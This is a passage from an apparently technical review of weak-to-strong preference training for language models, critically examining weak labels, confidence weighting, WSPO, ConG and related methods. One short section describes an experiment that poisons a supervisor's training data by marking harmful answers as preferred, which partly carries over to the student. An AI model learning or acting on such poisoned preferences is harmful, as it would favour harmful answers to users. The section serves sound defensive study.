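| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 | 4.42 | 4.17 |

Students scored higher with weak labels than with human labels in every row, and so did students from other model families. On HH-RLHF, Mistral-7B scored 7.90 with weak labels and 7.19 with human labels, Llama-2-7B 8.52 and 8.20, and Gemma-7B 7.49 and 7.28. Two other gold reward models also favored weak labels for the OPT students, except that one scored the 1.3B student slightly higher with human labels.

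These comparisons are not fully independent, because all the students on a dataset learned from one supervisor's labels on one random split. Tao and Li therefore repeated the 1.3B experiment on five other splits of HH-RLHF. The average score was 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human labels, with reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14. Those variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.35 between splits, more than twice the gap between the averages. If the reported figures are actually standard deviations, the gap is still only about the same size as the variation between splits. The results support the claim that weak labels matched human labels, but they don't establish that weak labels were better.

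GPT-4's comparisons of answers from the two kinds of student also suggest that they perform about equally well. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the weakly supervised student's answer about half the time for all five students tested. A sample that small could easily miss a difference of several percentage points in either direction.

In another experiment, the score only loosely followed the supply of human labels. Tao and Li varied the share of the dataset used, with its human labels, to train the supervisor, and trained the students on the rest. With a sixteenth of the labels, about 6,250 pairs, OPT-125M trained a 1.3B student to 4.31, almost as high as the 4.37 of a student trained on human labels. But the student trained on human labels had about 93,750 pairs to learn from here, and it scored 4.63 in the main experiment with only 50,000. Its score was 0.26 lower with nearly twice the human-labelled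 data, a larger difference than the 0.21 by which weak labels beat human ones in the main experiment.

### Larger supervisors did not help much

Tao and Li tested whether larger models give better labels by training the same 1.3B student on labels from four supervisors. The student scored 4.84 with OPT-125M, 4.78 with OPT-1.3B, 4.91 with Llama-3-8B and 4.52 with GPT-4. These scores differ by at most 0.39, about the size of the variation between splits, so the experiment can't rank the supervisors.

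The comparison with GPT-4 was also uneven, because GPT-4 was the only supervisor that had not been trained on human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF. A fair test of general ability would prepare every supervisor the same way, either by fine-tuning GPT-4 on those pairs too or by prompting OPT-125M without fine-tuning it. Without fine-tuning, a model that small would probably do little better than chance.

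Among supervisors trained the same way, size makes only a modest difference. Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes to predict human preferences. On average across harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries, the 0.5B model matched human preferences on 62.5 per cent of pairs and the 7B model on 65.7 per cent. More training data soon stopped helping. OPT-125M's average agreement rose from 60.4 per cent with a tenth of the dataset to 64.8 per cent with three tenths, but reached only 64.9 per cent with half.

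The plateau may be this low partly because many human choices in these datasets are close to arbitrary, so no supervisor could predict them well. If so, a supervisor's size would matter more on data with clearer right answers.

A developer who already has 50,000 human labels could also train the student on them directly, which the main experiment doesn't test. Because the dataset was split in half at random, that student should score about the same as the one trained on human labels from the other half. Weak labels save money only when the human-labelled set is too small to train the student well but large enough to train a supervisor.

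### Why labels that contradicted people still helped

The supervisor, OPT-125M, chose the same answer as the crowd workers in only 60.6 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Tao and Li trained one 1.3B student only on pairs where the weak label matched the human label, and another only on pairs where it didn't, so every label in the second student's training data was the opposite of what a person had chosen.

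They also ran a control with random errors. They took the human labels and reversed 39.4 per cent of them at random, so that the same share disagreed with people. Here are the gold rewards for both versions, with the change from the student before any fine-tuning in brackets:

| Pairs used for training | Errors made by the weak model | Errors made at random |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 (+2.61) | 3.91 (+1.69) |
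| Only pairs that match human labels | 4.78 (+2.56) | 4.57 (+2.35) |
| Only pairs that contradict human labels | 4.01 (+1.79) | 1.53 (−0.69) |

Training on only the contradicted pairs achieved more than two thirds of the improvement from the full weakly labelled set. The control shows that labels still mattered in this experiment. Reversing human labels at random made the student worse than before training. With 60.6 per cent agreement in both cases, the student trained on the weak model's labels scored 0.93 higher than the one trained on randomly corrupted labels. So it matters which labels are wrong as well as how many, a distinction that is also important in theoretical work on label noise.

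Several explanations could account for the table, and they make different predictions.

One possible explanation is that SFT produced much of the improvement. The student scored about 2.2 on the gold reward model's scale before training, while even the answers that people had rejected averaged 4.23. Learning to write like almost any answer in the dataset should therefore raise the score. In a separate test, weakly labelled DPO without the SFT stage reached 3.83, so SFT added about 1 point. But SFT can't fully explain the result, because the student trained on randomly reversed labels got worse, even though it also went through SFT if it followed the main procedure.

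On the pairs where OPT-125M disagreed with people, its chosen answers averaged 5.17 and its rejected answers 5.53, so DPO pushed the student only slightly in the wrong direction. On randomly reversed pairs, the gap would be about 1.5, the average difference between human-chosen and human-rejected answers. SFT may have raised both students' scores, after which DPO did little harm to the student trained on OPT-125M's labels and a great deal to the other. Tao and Li don't report results for a student trained with SFT alone, which would show how much of the 1.79 points came from imitation.

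The second explanation is that people's choices were unreliable on the pairs where the weak supervisor disagreed with them. GPT-4 sided with the supervisor on 46 per cent of these pairs, close to the gold reward model's 44.3 per cent. Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 ten times which answer was better in each of 100 pairs. On average, GPT-4 made its more common choice 84 per cent of the time when the supervisor and people had agreed, and 66 per cent of the time when they had disagreed. Choosing at random would give about 62 per cent, so GPT-4 was close to guessing on the disputed pairs.

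This explains why the weak model's mistakes did so little harm. The model mostly reversed labels on pairs whose answers were similar in quality, whereas random errors were just as likely to affect pairs with a clear winner. This also explains why the two students trained only on matching labels got different scores, although both had the same number of pairs and all their labels agreed with people's. The pairs on which OPT-125M had agreed with people had a larger average gap in quality, 2.27 points against about 1.5, and so gave the student a clearer training signal.

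But noise in the human labels can't explain why weak labels would be *better*. On the disputed pairs, both the gold reward model and GPT-4 agreed with the human labels slightly more often than with the weak model's. If those judgments are right, human labels should have trained a slightly better student. Chance could explain why weak labels did better instead, given how much scores varied between splits.

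The gold reward model's preferences could also account for it. In one disputed pair, a user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The crowd worker preferred a reply that asks whether the user means particular nutrients, while OPT-125M preferred one that names kale, broccoli and cabbage. The gold reward model gave the list 6.82 and the question 3.25. In another example, about electricity grids, people chose the answer that asked for clarification, while OPT-125M and the gold reward model preferred the one that didn't. If the gold reward model tends to give clarifying questions low scores, a student that has learned to avoid them will score well whether or not users are better served. Tao and Li picked these examples to illustrate weak labels that the gold model agreed with, so the examples show only that such a tendency is possible. Using several gold reward models doesn't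 rule this out, since they may share the same tendency.

The same ablation helps reconcile this study with Burns and colleagues' result. If OPT-125M writes worse answers than its students, as its size suggests, the performance gap recovered (PGR) by Tao and Li's students exceeds 1. Tao and Li present this as a challenge to the earlier finding, but Burns and colleagues measured agreement with human labels, so every disputed close call lowered a student's score. A student can write good answers without learning to predict those close calls.

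### Weighting labels by the supervisor's confidence

If a weak supervisor mostly errs on close calls, its uncertainty should indicate which labels are less reliable. Afzali and colleagues developed this idea into confidence-weighted preference optimisation. Their supervisor is an ordinary reward model built from OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B. They train it on human labels for 30 per cent of the pairs and use it to label the rest.

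Suppose the supervisor gives the chosen answer a score of $s_c$ and the rejected one a score of $s_r$. The weight of the pair is

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_c-s_r)-0.5\big),$$

and the student's loss on that pair is multiplied by $C$. Because the chosen answer always has the higher score, $\sigma(s_c-s_r)$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and $C$ between 0 and 1.

If the two answers in a pair score 1.2 and 1.0, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference of 0.2 into a 55 per cent chance that the chosen answer is better, so $C$ is about 0.10. If they score 3.0 and 1.0, the chance is 88 per cent and $C$ is about 0.76. The student's loss on the second pair therefore counts more than seven times as much.

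If those probabilities are accurate, the weight is the fraction of labels that are right minus the fraction that are wrong. Out of 100 pairs with a 55 per cent chance, 55 labels would be right and 45 wrong, giving a weight of 0.10. With an 88 per cent chance, the weight would be 0.76. It therefore measures how much a model should learn, on balance, from a label of that kind. But a small model can also be confidently wrong. Afzali and colleagues show one pair on which the supervisor contradicted the human choice with a weight of 0.9999. They call the weight "well-calibrated", but they show only that it stays between 0 and 1.

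The best evidence for using confidence comes from a simple filtering experiment. Afzali and colleagues compared students trained on all of a weak supervisor's labels with students trained on only the most confident 30 per cent of the same labels. They measured gold reward accuracy, the share of prompts on which a reward model prefers the trained student's answer to that of a student that has had only SFT. Filtering raised the average across the harmless, helpful and combined versions of HH-RLHF from 66.7 to 70.0 per cent for OPT-1.3B and from 60.8 to 66.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that filtering helps when weak labels are poor, since these supervisors matched human labels on only about 63 per cent of the combined dataset.

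Weighting did better than filtering in all six comparisons, and it doesn't require a cut-off. The choice of weighting function also seems to matter. Using $\sigma(s_c-s_r)$ itself as the weight, which gives even the most doubtful pair half the weight of the most certain one, lowered the average for the Qwen models from 72.7 to 69.4.

The main comparison tested weighting with three training losses. One was DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) aims for a fixed margin between two answers, which guards against overfitting. Robust DPO (rDPO) corrects for an assumed rate of reversed labels, which Afzali and colleagues set at 10 per cent. The unweighted labels came from their version of Tao and Li's method. These are average gold reward accuracies over HH-RLHF, TL;DR and a third dataset, UltraFeedback Binarized:

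| Student and loss | Human labels | Weak labels, unweighted | Weak labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, DPO | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| OPT-13B, IPO | 58.3 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| OPT-13B, rDPO | 56.3 | 55.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IPO | 74.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rDPO | 73.5 | 74.6 | 77.3 |

On average, weighted labels beat both alternatives by a little over 3 percentage points, and they came first in 15 of the 18 combinations of student, loss and dataset. That consistency is more persuasive than any single result, because each result comes from one training run. When Afzali and colleagues divided the test prompts into three groups, scores typically varied by 2 to 4 points between groups, and this doesn't include variation from retraining the models.

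The heading "human labels" is inaccurate for UltraFeedback Binarized, whose preferences come from scores that GPT-4 gave to each answer, so a win on that dataset is a win over labels from a large AI model. The two kinds of weak label also differed in more than weighting. The weighted labels came from a supervisor with a score output and the unweighted ones from a supervisor's implicit reward, and Afzali and colleagues found the first kind of supervisor much more accurate. The table therefore shows the combined effect of a better supervisor and weighting.

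### Twenty per cent of the labels, and other comparisons with people

According to Afzali and colleagues, a student trained with human labels on 20 per cent of the data outperformed one trained with human labels on all of it, by 70.3 to 69.7. Each score comes from a single run, and the 0.6-point gap is too small to show that the cheaper method is better.

It is also unclear what the 69.7 refers to. The paper says this analysis uses HH-RLHF, where the student with full human labels scored 71.9 on the combined dataset. The figure 69.7 is the mean of that student's scores on the harmless and helpful subsets, 69.2 and 70.2. The student with 20 per cent of the labels scored below the 71.9.

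With 30 per cent of the human labels, the weighted method beat full human labelling in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was OPT-1.3B on the combined HH-RLHF data, where it scored 69.9 against 71.9 for full human labelling. The largest win was 12.3 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on the helpful subset. A comparison more useful to developers with few human labels is between training the student directly on those labels and using them to train a supervisor. Afzali and colleagues tested this too, and the supervisor with weighting did better at every number of labels they tried.

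The advantage over human labels was smaller for larger Qwen students. On HH-RLHF it was 9.9 points for the 1.5B student, 7.3 for the 3B, 4.1 for the 7B and 1.8 for the 14B, and on TL;DR it fell from 8.5 to 1.8. At 14B, unweighted weak labels did slightly better than weighted ones on HH-RLHF. With OPT students, the advantage also shrank on TL;DR but showed no clear trend on HH-RLHF. Afzali and colleagues suggest that larger students have less room to improve because they start from a stronger SFT model. This may be right, but the trend doesn't suggest that the method would keep its advantage with students far more capable than their supervisors.

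More awkwardly, the human baseline changes from one table to another. For OPT-1.3B trained on human labels for HH-RLHF, the paper reports 71.5 in its comparison of student sizes and 64.4 in its filtering experiment. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two figures are 71.1 and 61.8. The experiments may have differed, but the paper describes the condition in the same terms. For OPT-1.3B, the weighted method's 69.9 is below the higher baseline and well above the lower one, so whether it beats human labels depends on which baseline is used. The claim that a confident subset of weak labels does much better than human labels also depends on the lower baselines. Against the higher ones, the filtered students would be 3.8 points behind for OPT and only 0.2 ahead for Qwen.

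The metric probably also biases the comparison. Every student begins with SFT on the answers marked as chosen in its own labels, so students trained on human labels and students trained on weak labels start from different SFT models. Gold reward accuracy measures improvement over "the SFT model". If that means each student's own starting point, as the description suggests, better labels produce a stronger baseline as well as a stronger student.

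Tao and Li's data give a rough idea of how much this matters. On HH-RLHF, the answers humans chose had an average gold reward of 5.77 and those OPT-125M chose averaged 5.63, so the two starting points would be close. With almost random labels, the chosen answers would average only about 5.0, and the student would have a noticeably easier opponent.

Comparing students directly avoids the problem. Afzali and colleagues compared a Qwen2.5-7B student trained on weighted labels with one trained on human labels, and a reward model scored the first student's answers higher more than half the time on all four datasets. This is better evidence for the method than the main table, but it still depends on a reward model's scores, which may again favour direct replies. Asked how to keep a nature journal, one SFT student replied only with questions about what kind of journal the user wanted, and scored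 −7.88. The student trained on weighted labels gave a short list of things to record and scored 15.44.

The comparison may also have understated the value of human labels. OPT-13B scored only 56.9 after training on human labels for HH-RLHF, where a score of 50 would mean no improvement over its SFT starting point. Afzali and colleagues list a $\beta$ of 0.5 for all their students, which keeps them close to the reference model. In Tao and Li's tests, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the gold reward from 4.63 to 4.04 with human labels and from 4.84 to 4.44 with weak labels, so the advantage of weak labels nearly doubled. The best setting may differ between the two kinds of label, and a comparison that tuned each separately might give a different result.

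### What it means if almost random labels do as well

Afzali and colleagues also measured how often a supervisor trained by Tao and Li's method agreed with people. On HH-RLHF, OPT-125M agreed 52.1 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-0.5B 52.6 per cent, compared with 63.8 and 63.2 per cent when the same models were trained as ordinary reward models. They use these figures to argue for their own supervisor. Yet students trained on labels from the 52 per cent supervisors did about as well as students trained on human labels. With DPO on HH-RLHF, OPT-13B scored 56.7 with the weak labels and 56.9 with the human ones, while Qwen2.5-14B scored 81.4 with the weak labels and 78.8 with the human ones.

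The explanation that worked for Tao and Li's labels doesn't work here. A supervisor that is always right on clear pairs and guesses at random on the rest would reach 60.6 per cent agreement if 21 per cent of pairs were clear, and 52.1 per cent if only about 4 per cent were. But reward models reach 64 per cent on HH-RLHF, which they couldn't do if so few of its pairs were clear.

The 52 per cent figure may not describe the labels that trained the students. The main text of Afzali and colleagues' paper describes a supervisor that prefers the answer to which it assigns a higher probability. An appendix describes the implicit reward, which compares that probability with the reference model's. Probability alone tends to favour short answers, however bad, because an answer's probability is a product with one factor for every token, each no greater than 1. Dividing by the reference model's probability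 largely removes this bias. If the researchers measured agreement using probability alone but labelled the data using the implicit reward, the labels may have been better than 52 per cent. Tao and Li's figure of 60.6 per cent for OPT-125M makes this plausible, although they used more human labels and a different selection of pairs.

If the 52 per cent figure is correct, gold reward accuracy in this experiment barely depended on label quality. DPO might have raised the score for some other reason, or the weaker starting point might have hidden the damage from bad labels. Either way, matching human labels would not be an achievement, because random labels could do it too. The confidence-weighted results would be in less doubt, since they differ from both of the others, but beating human labels would mean less if the student had learned almost nothing from them.

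Training a student on random labels would distinguish between these possibilities. Tao and Li ran a similar control, in which they randomly corrupted 39.4 per cent of the human labels. The score fell from 4.63 to 3.91, which shows that their measure does respond to label quality. Afzali and colleagues report no such control for their measure. Until someone runs one, Tao and Li's experiments are the stronger evidence that weak labels can match human labels, though they provide less evidence on whether weak labels can do better.

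### When the supervisor meets new answers or bad labels

In all these experiments, the supervisor judged answers from the same dataset it had learned from. Many developers instead let the student write new answers during training and have a reward model compare them. Afzali and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-3B as the student and their 0.5B supervisor as the judge. The student reached a gold reward accuracy of 55.1 on HH-RLHF and 46.2 on TL;DR, so on summaries it was worse than its SFT starting point. When an existing reward model of about the same size replaced the supervisor as judge, the student reached 85.3 and 66.9.

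A small judge can therefore work in this setting, but this one failed. Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to the supervisor's training data. They used another language model's internal representations to compare the student's new answers with those in the dataset, and found that the two groups were clearly separate. Their paper may understate the loss. It gives scores of 61.3 and 56.6 for the same student, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the fixed dataset, but elsewhere it reports those scores for OPT-13B. Its earlier scores for Qwen2.5-3B are 73.3 and 62.7.

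Weighting by confidence is also a poor defence against a supervisor with the wrong preferences, because the supervisor can assign high confidence to wrong labels. Afzali and colleagues added pairs to the supervisor's training data in which the harmful answer was marked as preferred. As the share of such pairs rose from 5 to 20 per cent, the student's score on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3 to 65.1 with weighting and from 70.1 to 62.2 without it. Weighting reduced the damage at the higher shares, but the student still learned some of the preference for harmful answers.

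## Transferring a weak model's change in probabilities

A weak label records which of two answers the supervisor prefers, and a confidence weight roughly indicates how strongly. A small model trained on preferences holds more information than that. For any answer, the log ratio of its probability after this training to its probability before is the implicit reward without its factor of $\beta$, and a larger model can train on this log ratio directly.

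Wenhong Zhu and colleagues built a training method (WSPO) on this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (ICLR 2025). With a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, WSPO raised the Arena-Hard score of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 39.70 to 49.60, while the score was 39.30 with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The phrase "stealing reward" in the paper's subtitle refers to the student taking over a reward that the small model has already learned. Zhu and colleagues also report an "amplification effect", in which the student shows the transferred behaviour more strongly than its supervisor. But one of the method's settings trains the student towards a larger change than the supervisor made, so some amplification is by design.

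### From the supervisor's shift to the student's target

Write $\pi_w$ for the weak model before preference training and $\pi_w^+$ for the same model afterwards. WSPO treats the change between them as the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_w^+(y\mid x)}{\pi_w(y\mid x)}.$$

Let $\pi_s$ be the student's starting point and $\gamma$ the price of straying from it. The result that underlies DPO then gives the best student:

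$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z'(x)}\,\pi_s(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\gamma}\Big)=\frac{1}{Z'(x)}\,\pi_s(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w^+(y\mid x)}{\pi_w(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

Taking logs and multiplying by $\gamma$ gives

$$\gamma\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_s(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_w^+(y\mid x)}{\pi_w(y\mid x)}-\gamma\log Z'(x).$$

WSPO drops the last term and trains the student, $\pi_\theta$, to make the remaining two sides equal by minimising their squared difference:

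$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_s(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_w^+(y\mid x)}{\pi_w(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

This loss is computed on one answer at a time, without a label for which answer was preferred. An answer that preference training made less likely has a negative target. Zhu and colleagues could therefore train on rejected answers as well as chosen ones.

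Suppose preference training raises the weak model's log probability of an answer from −44 to −40, making the answer $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely. The student's target is a rise of 4 if $\gamma$ is 1, 8 if it is 0.5, and 40 if it is 0.1. If the student starts at a log probability of −38, it should end at −34, −30 or +2. A log probability of +2 is impossible, since it would mean a probability of about 7.4. At $\gamma=0.1$ the loss can therefore set a target that no model can reach, and the student moves as far toward it as training takes it.

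The missing term would prevent this, because dividing by $Z'(x)$ makes the target probabilities sum to one. The term cancels in DPO because DPO compares two answers, but WSPO uses each answer separately, so leaving the term out is an approximation.

The accuracy of the approximation depends heavily on $\gamma$. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the same model serves as supervisor and student, and preference training moves its probabilities from 25 and 75 per cent to 50 and 50. At $\gamma=1$ the targets are the trained model's probabilities, which add up to one, so dropping the term introduces no error. The targets add up to 1.33 at $\gamma=0.5$ and to about 256 at $\gamma=0.1$.

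Without the term, the student's targets for a given prompt can all be too high or too low by the same amount. The difference between two answers' targets stays correct, so the student still learns which answer is better and by how much. But DPO's loss depends only on that difference, which DPO can widen by making both answers less likely. For example, DPO might lower the weak model's log-probability for the chosen answer from −44 to −46 and for the rejected one from −44 to −52. This widens the difference as intended, but WSPO then trains the student to avoid both answers without indicating what to write instead. A loss on the difference between the two answers would remove the problem but require two answers per prompt.

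### How much of the amplification comes from gamma

If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the student's target is twice the supervisor's shift. The loss then trains the student to move further than its supervisor, so a larger shift in the student doesn't show that larger models absorb preferences more readily. The relevant test of that claim is at $\gamma=1$.

The setting also complicates the comparison with DPO. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the weak model's log ratio equals its original reward $r_0$ divided by $\beta$, the penalty in its own preference training. The best student is therefore proportional to $\pi_s\exp(r_0/(\beta\gamma))$. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.1, the student trains as though its penalty were 0.01. A DPO student with the usual $\beta$ of 0.1 has a penalty ten times larger and might do worse for that reason alone. Tao and Li's students also scored lower with a larger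 $\beta$.

The effect of a given $\gamma$ also depends on the supervisor. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* that nobody can recover $\beta$ or the scale of the original reward from the two versions of the weak model. A value that is mild for one pair of models may be drastic for another.

A test in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) helps isolate the effect of exaggerating a shift, because the same small model was both supervisor and student. The researchers trained the model with DPO, then generated answers by exaggerating the difference between the model before and after DPO. They then trained the original model to imitate those answers. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 13.8 per cent at the start, 29.4 after DPO and 33.3 after imitation alone. On Arena-Hard,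 the three scores were 33.8, 44.3 and 51.8.

So a model can outperform its own preference-trained version without a stronger student. The gain isn't reliable, though. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 29.3 to 31.6 on Arena-Hard but fell from 31.4 to 30.9 on AlpacaEval 2. WSPO also differs from this procedure by fitting log ratios instead of imitating text. Still, the Qwen result is a good reason not to attribute all of WSPO's amplification to the size of its student.

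Work on distillation, in which a student learns to match a teacher's output probabilities, has arrived at the same setting. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) multiplies the log ratio by a factor $\lambda$, which corresponds to $1/\gamma$. Values above 1 push the student past the teacher, which the paper calls "reward extrapolation". *REOPD* (2026) points out that applying the same multiplier to every log ratio can blow up extreme values. With a factor of 10, a token's log ratio of 0.1 becomes 1, and a log ratio of 3 becomes 30. If the 3 came from a quirk of the small model, the multiplier amplifies that quirk in the student too.

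### The results on Qwen2

Zhu and colleagues first tested the method on summary length, which can be measured by counting words and so needs no judge. They also tried it on dialogue from HH-RLHF. The main experiment used UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4's scores. They trained Qwen2-1.5B on these preferences, measured the change in its probabilities, and transferred that change to Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The larger model gained 9.9 points on Arena-Hard, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 30.73 to 47.04 per cent.

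An even smaller supervisor, with 0.5 billion parameters, also worked. DPO had not improved this model's own benchmark performance, but the change DPO made to its probabilities still brought the 7B student to 45.00 on Arena-Hard. The small model may have learned what GPT-4 prefers without being able to write answers good enough to show it. A model that small will lose nearly every comparison with GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, whatever its preferences, but its log ratios could still carry useful information, as OPT-125M's labels did in Tao and Li's study.

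The 0.5B model may instead have passed on something generic, such as a preference for long, well-organised answers. The benchmark scores are consistent with both explanations. A useful control would be a small model whose preference training rewarded only length.

With a base model, which has had no instruction tuning, the score rose only from 7.70 to 9.30. This fits the view that WSPO brings out abilities that earlier training has already made accessible. On this view, an instruction-tuned 7B model can already write the better answer and WSPO makes it more likely to do so, but shifting a model's preferences adds little when the ability is not yet accessible.

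Three features of the main experiment affect how far to trust the headline comparison. The first is that the preferences came from a strong model. The 1.5B model learned GPT-4's preferences from UltraFeedback, and a GPT-4 model judges both benchmarks. The experiment therefore tests how well strong feedback survives being passed through a small model. This is useful to a developer who wants to do preference training once, cheaply, and reuse it on larger models. It is weaker evidence about supervisors whose own judgement is poor, the case that interested Burns and colleagues.

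The DPO baseline is also surprisingly bad, since it finished below the model it started from. The paper includes a sweep of DPO's $\beta$, but other factors could also have limited it. UltraFeedback's answers come from a mixture of other models, and an already well-trained chat model may have little to learn from comparing two answers unlike its own. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, DPO added 10.5 points on Arena-Hard to a 3B Qwen model when trained on the model's own answers, ranked by a reward model. The models and data differ, so this result doesn't show what a better DPO run would have scored with Qwen2-7B, but it suggests that 39.30 is a weak baseline.

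Some of WSPO's gains may come from longer answers. An answer's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a slight preference at each token adds up to a large reward for a long answer. Arena-Hard's ordinary score doesn't correct for length, and WSPO's gain on it is only slightly larger than the one Li and colleagues got by asking a model for more detail. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose by 16.3 points, well above the effect of length that remained in Dubois and colleagues' test, so length is unlikely to explain all of that gain.

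The paper repeats the transfer from a 1-billion-parameter to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but in every experiment both models come from the same family. The loss doesn't require this, because it uses the total log probability of a piece of text, which any language model can compute even if it splits the text into different tokens.

### Adding the shift while the large model writes

The same log ratio had an earlier use that involves no training of the large model at all. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) introduced emulated fine-tuning, which adds a small model's change to the large model's log probabilities each time it picks a token. For a candidate token $v$,

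$$\log p(v)=\log\pi_s(v)+\log\pi_w^+(v)-\log\pi_w(v)+\text{constant}.$$

Suppose the large model is choosing between two tokens and gives the first a probability of 20 per cent and the second 80. Fine-tuning has doubled the small model's probability for the first token, from 25 to 50 per cent, and multiplied its probability for the second by two thirds, from 75 to 50. Applying these factors to the large model's probabilities gives 0.40 and 0.53, and after rescaling the first token has a probability of 43 per cent. Squaring the factors first, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma=0.5$, would raise this to 69 per cent, and raising them to the tenth power would make the first token almost certain. The rescaling constant is easy to compute here because a model has a limited vocabulary at each step, whereas the possible answers to a prompt are practically endless.

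*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) applied the same arithmetic to Llama 2, adding the difference between the 7B chat and base models to the 13B and 70B base models. On average, this closed 91.1 and 88.1 per cent, respectively, of the gap between each larger base model and Meta's chat version. These figures are not comparable with the performance gap recovered (PGR), because they measure improvement from the untuned large model's performance, which is usually lower than the weak supervisor's performance, the starting point for PGR.

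Both methods need models that share a vocabulary, and both need the large model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) needs neither, because the small models only read text that the large model has written. The large model writes several candidate continuations, and the search keeps those with the highest log ratio under the small pair. With a 7B model called Zephyr and its untuned version as the pair, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.4 to 37.9 per cent for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 16.0 to 20.1 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The large models improved even though the small models' own win rates were only about 10 per cent.

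All three methods leave the large model unchanged, which makes it easy to swap one set of preferences for another. However, two small models have to run alongside it for every answer, and the search also discards most of what the large model writes. WSPO needs its extra computation only once, during training. Search can only choose among things the large model was already inclined to write, so an extreme log ratio can't force an absurd word into the answer, as it could with a target of +40.

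### Turning the shift into training text

The method of *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (ConG) has the small pair write the student's training answers. It uses contrastive decoding, which scores each candidate token by

$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_w^+(v)}{\pi_w(v)}+\alpha\log\pi_w^+(v).$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary decoding from the trained small model, and at $\alpha=0$ only the change in probability counts. Suppose two tokens each have a 50 per cent probability after preference training, one up from 25 per cent and the other down from 75. Ordinary decoding gives them equal weight, while contrastive decoding favours the one that rose. To keep out nonsense, the method considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. Otherwise it would favour a token whose probability had risen a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million.

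The student first learns to imitate these answers by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a stage called ConG-S. It then generates its own answer to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the contrastive answer over its own.

The paper's proof that this decoding raises the implicit reward contains an error. It rewrites the scoring rule as $\pi_w^+$ times an exponential of the reward, but the first factor should be $(\pi_w^+)^{\alpha}$. With the correct factor, the conclusion can fail for answers sampled at random. For example, if preference training had only squared every probability and rescaled, contrastive decoding at $\alpha=0$ would restore the original model. The claim does hold at each step in the experiments, which always take the top-scoring token, because giving the shift more weight can never lead to a token with a smaller shift. Consistent with this, the measured implicit reward fell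 steadily as $\alpha$ rose. A separate reward model's scores stayed fairly high up to $\alpha=0.5$ and then dropped.

The main experiment used 3B supervisors with 7B and 8B students. It also includes the closest thing to an independent replication of WSPO, and new tests of Tao and Li's weak labels and Burns and colleagues' confidence loss.

| Training of the student | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama3-8B, Arena-Hard |
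|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 40.1 | 28.1 | 25.2 |
| Imitating the weak model before DPO | 17.8 | 31.3 | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| Imitating the weak model after DPO | 33.0 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 25.9 |
| Confidence loss | 21.2 | 32.1 | 16.7 | 13.5 |
| Tao and Li's weak labels | 36.8 | 52.0 | 30.8 | 34.0 |
| WSPO, altered data | 18.6 | 33.7 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| ConG-S | 38.7 | 57.8 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| ConG | 43.0 | 61.2 | 38.3 | 43.3 |

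(AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates; Arena-Hard scores are raw win rates.)

WSPO did serious harm here, but the researchers didn't run it as Zhu and colleagues had. They replaced UltraFeedback's answers with the weak model's, so that no method could draw on outside text, and they acknowledge that this hurts WSPO. They don't specify whether the weak model wrote those answers before or after its own preference training, which could matter. Imitating its earlier answers lowered the 7B student's AlpacaEval 2 score to 17.8, while imitating its later ones left the score at 33.0. If WSPO used the later answers, their quality can't explain the student's fall to 18.6, and WSPO's loss function itself must have done damage. The result casts doubt on WSPO's robustness to the choice of training text but leaves open whether the original gains would repeat.

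The same doubt applies to knowledge. After training with the altered WSPO, the Qwen student lost 3.4 points on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and 1.6 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. ConG changed both scores by less than half a point.

ConG's own gains are large and held up under other judges. With GPT-5 as judge, the Qwen student's length-controlled win rate rose from 27.0 to 37.6, and in a small human evaluation it rose from 35.5 to 45.8. Some of the improvement comes from longer answers. On AlpacaEval 2, ConG's raw win rate for Qwen was 51.9 and its length-controlled rate was 43.0, whereas the untrained student's two rates were within about 2 points of each other. For example, when asked who wears short shorts, the original Llama model made a one-line joke, while the trained one produced two lists.

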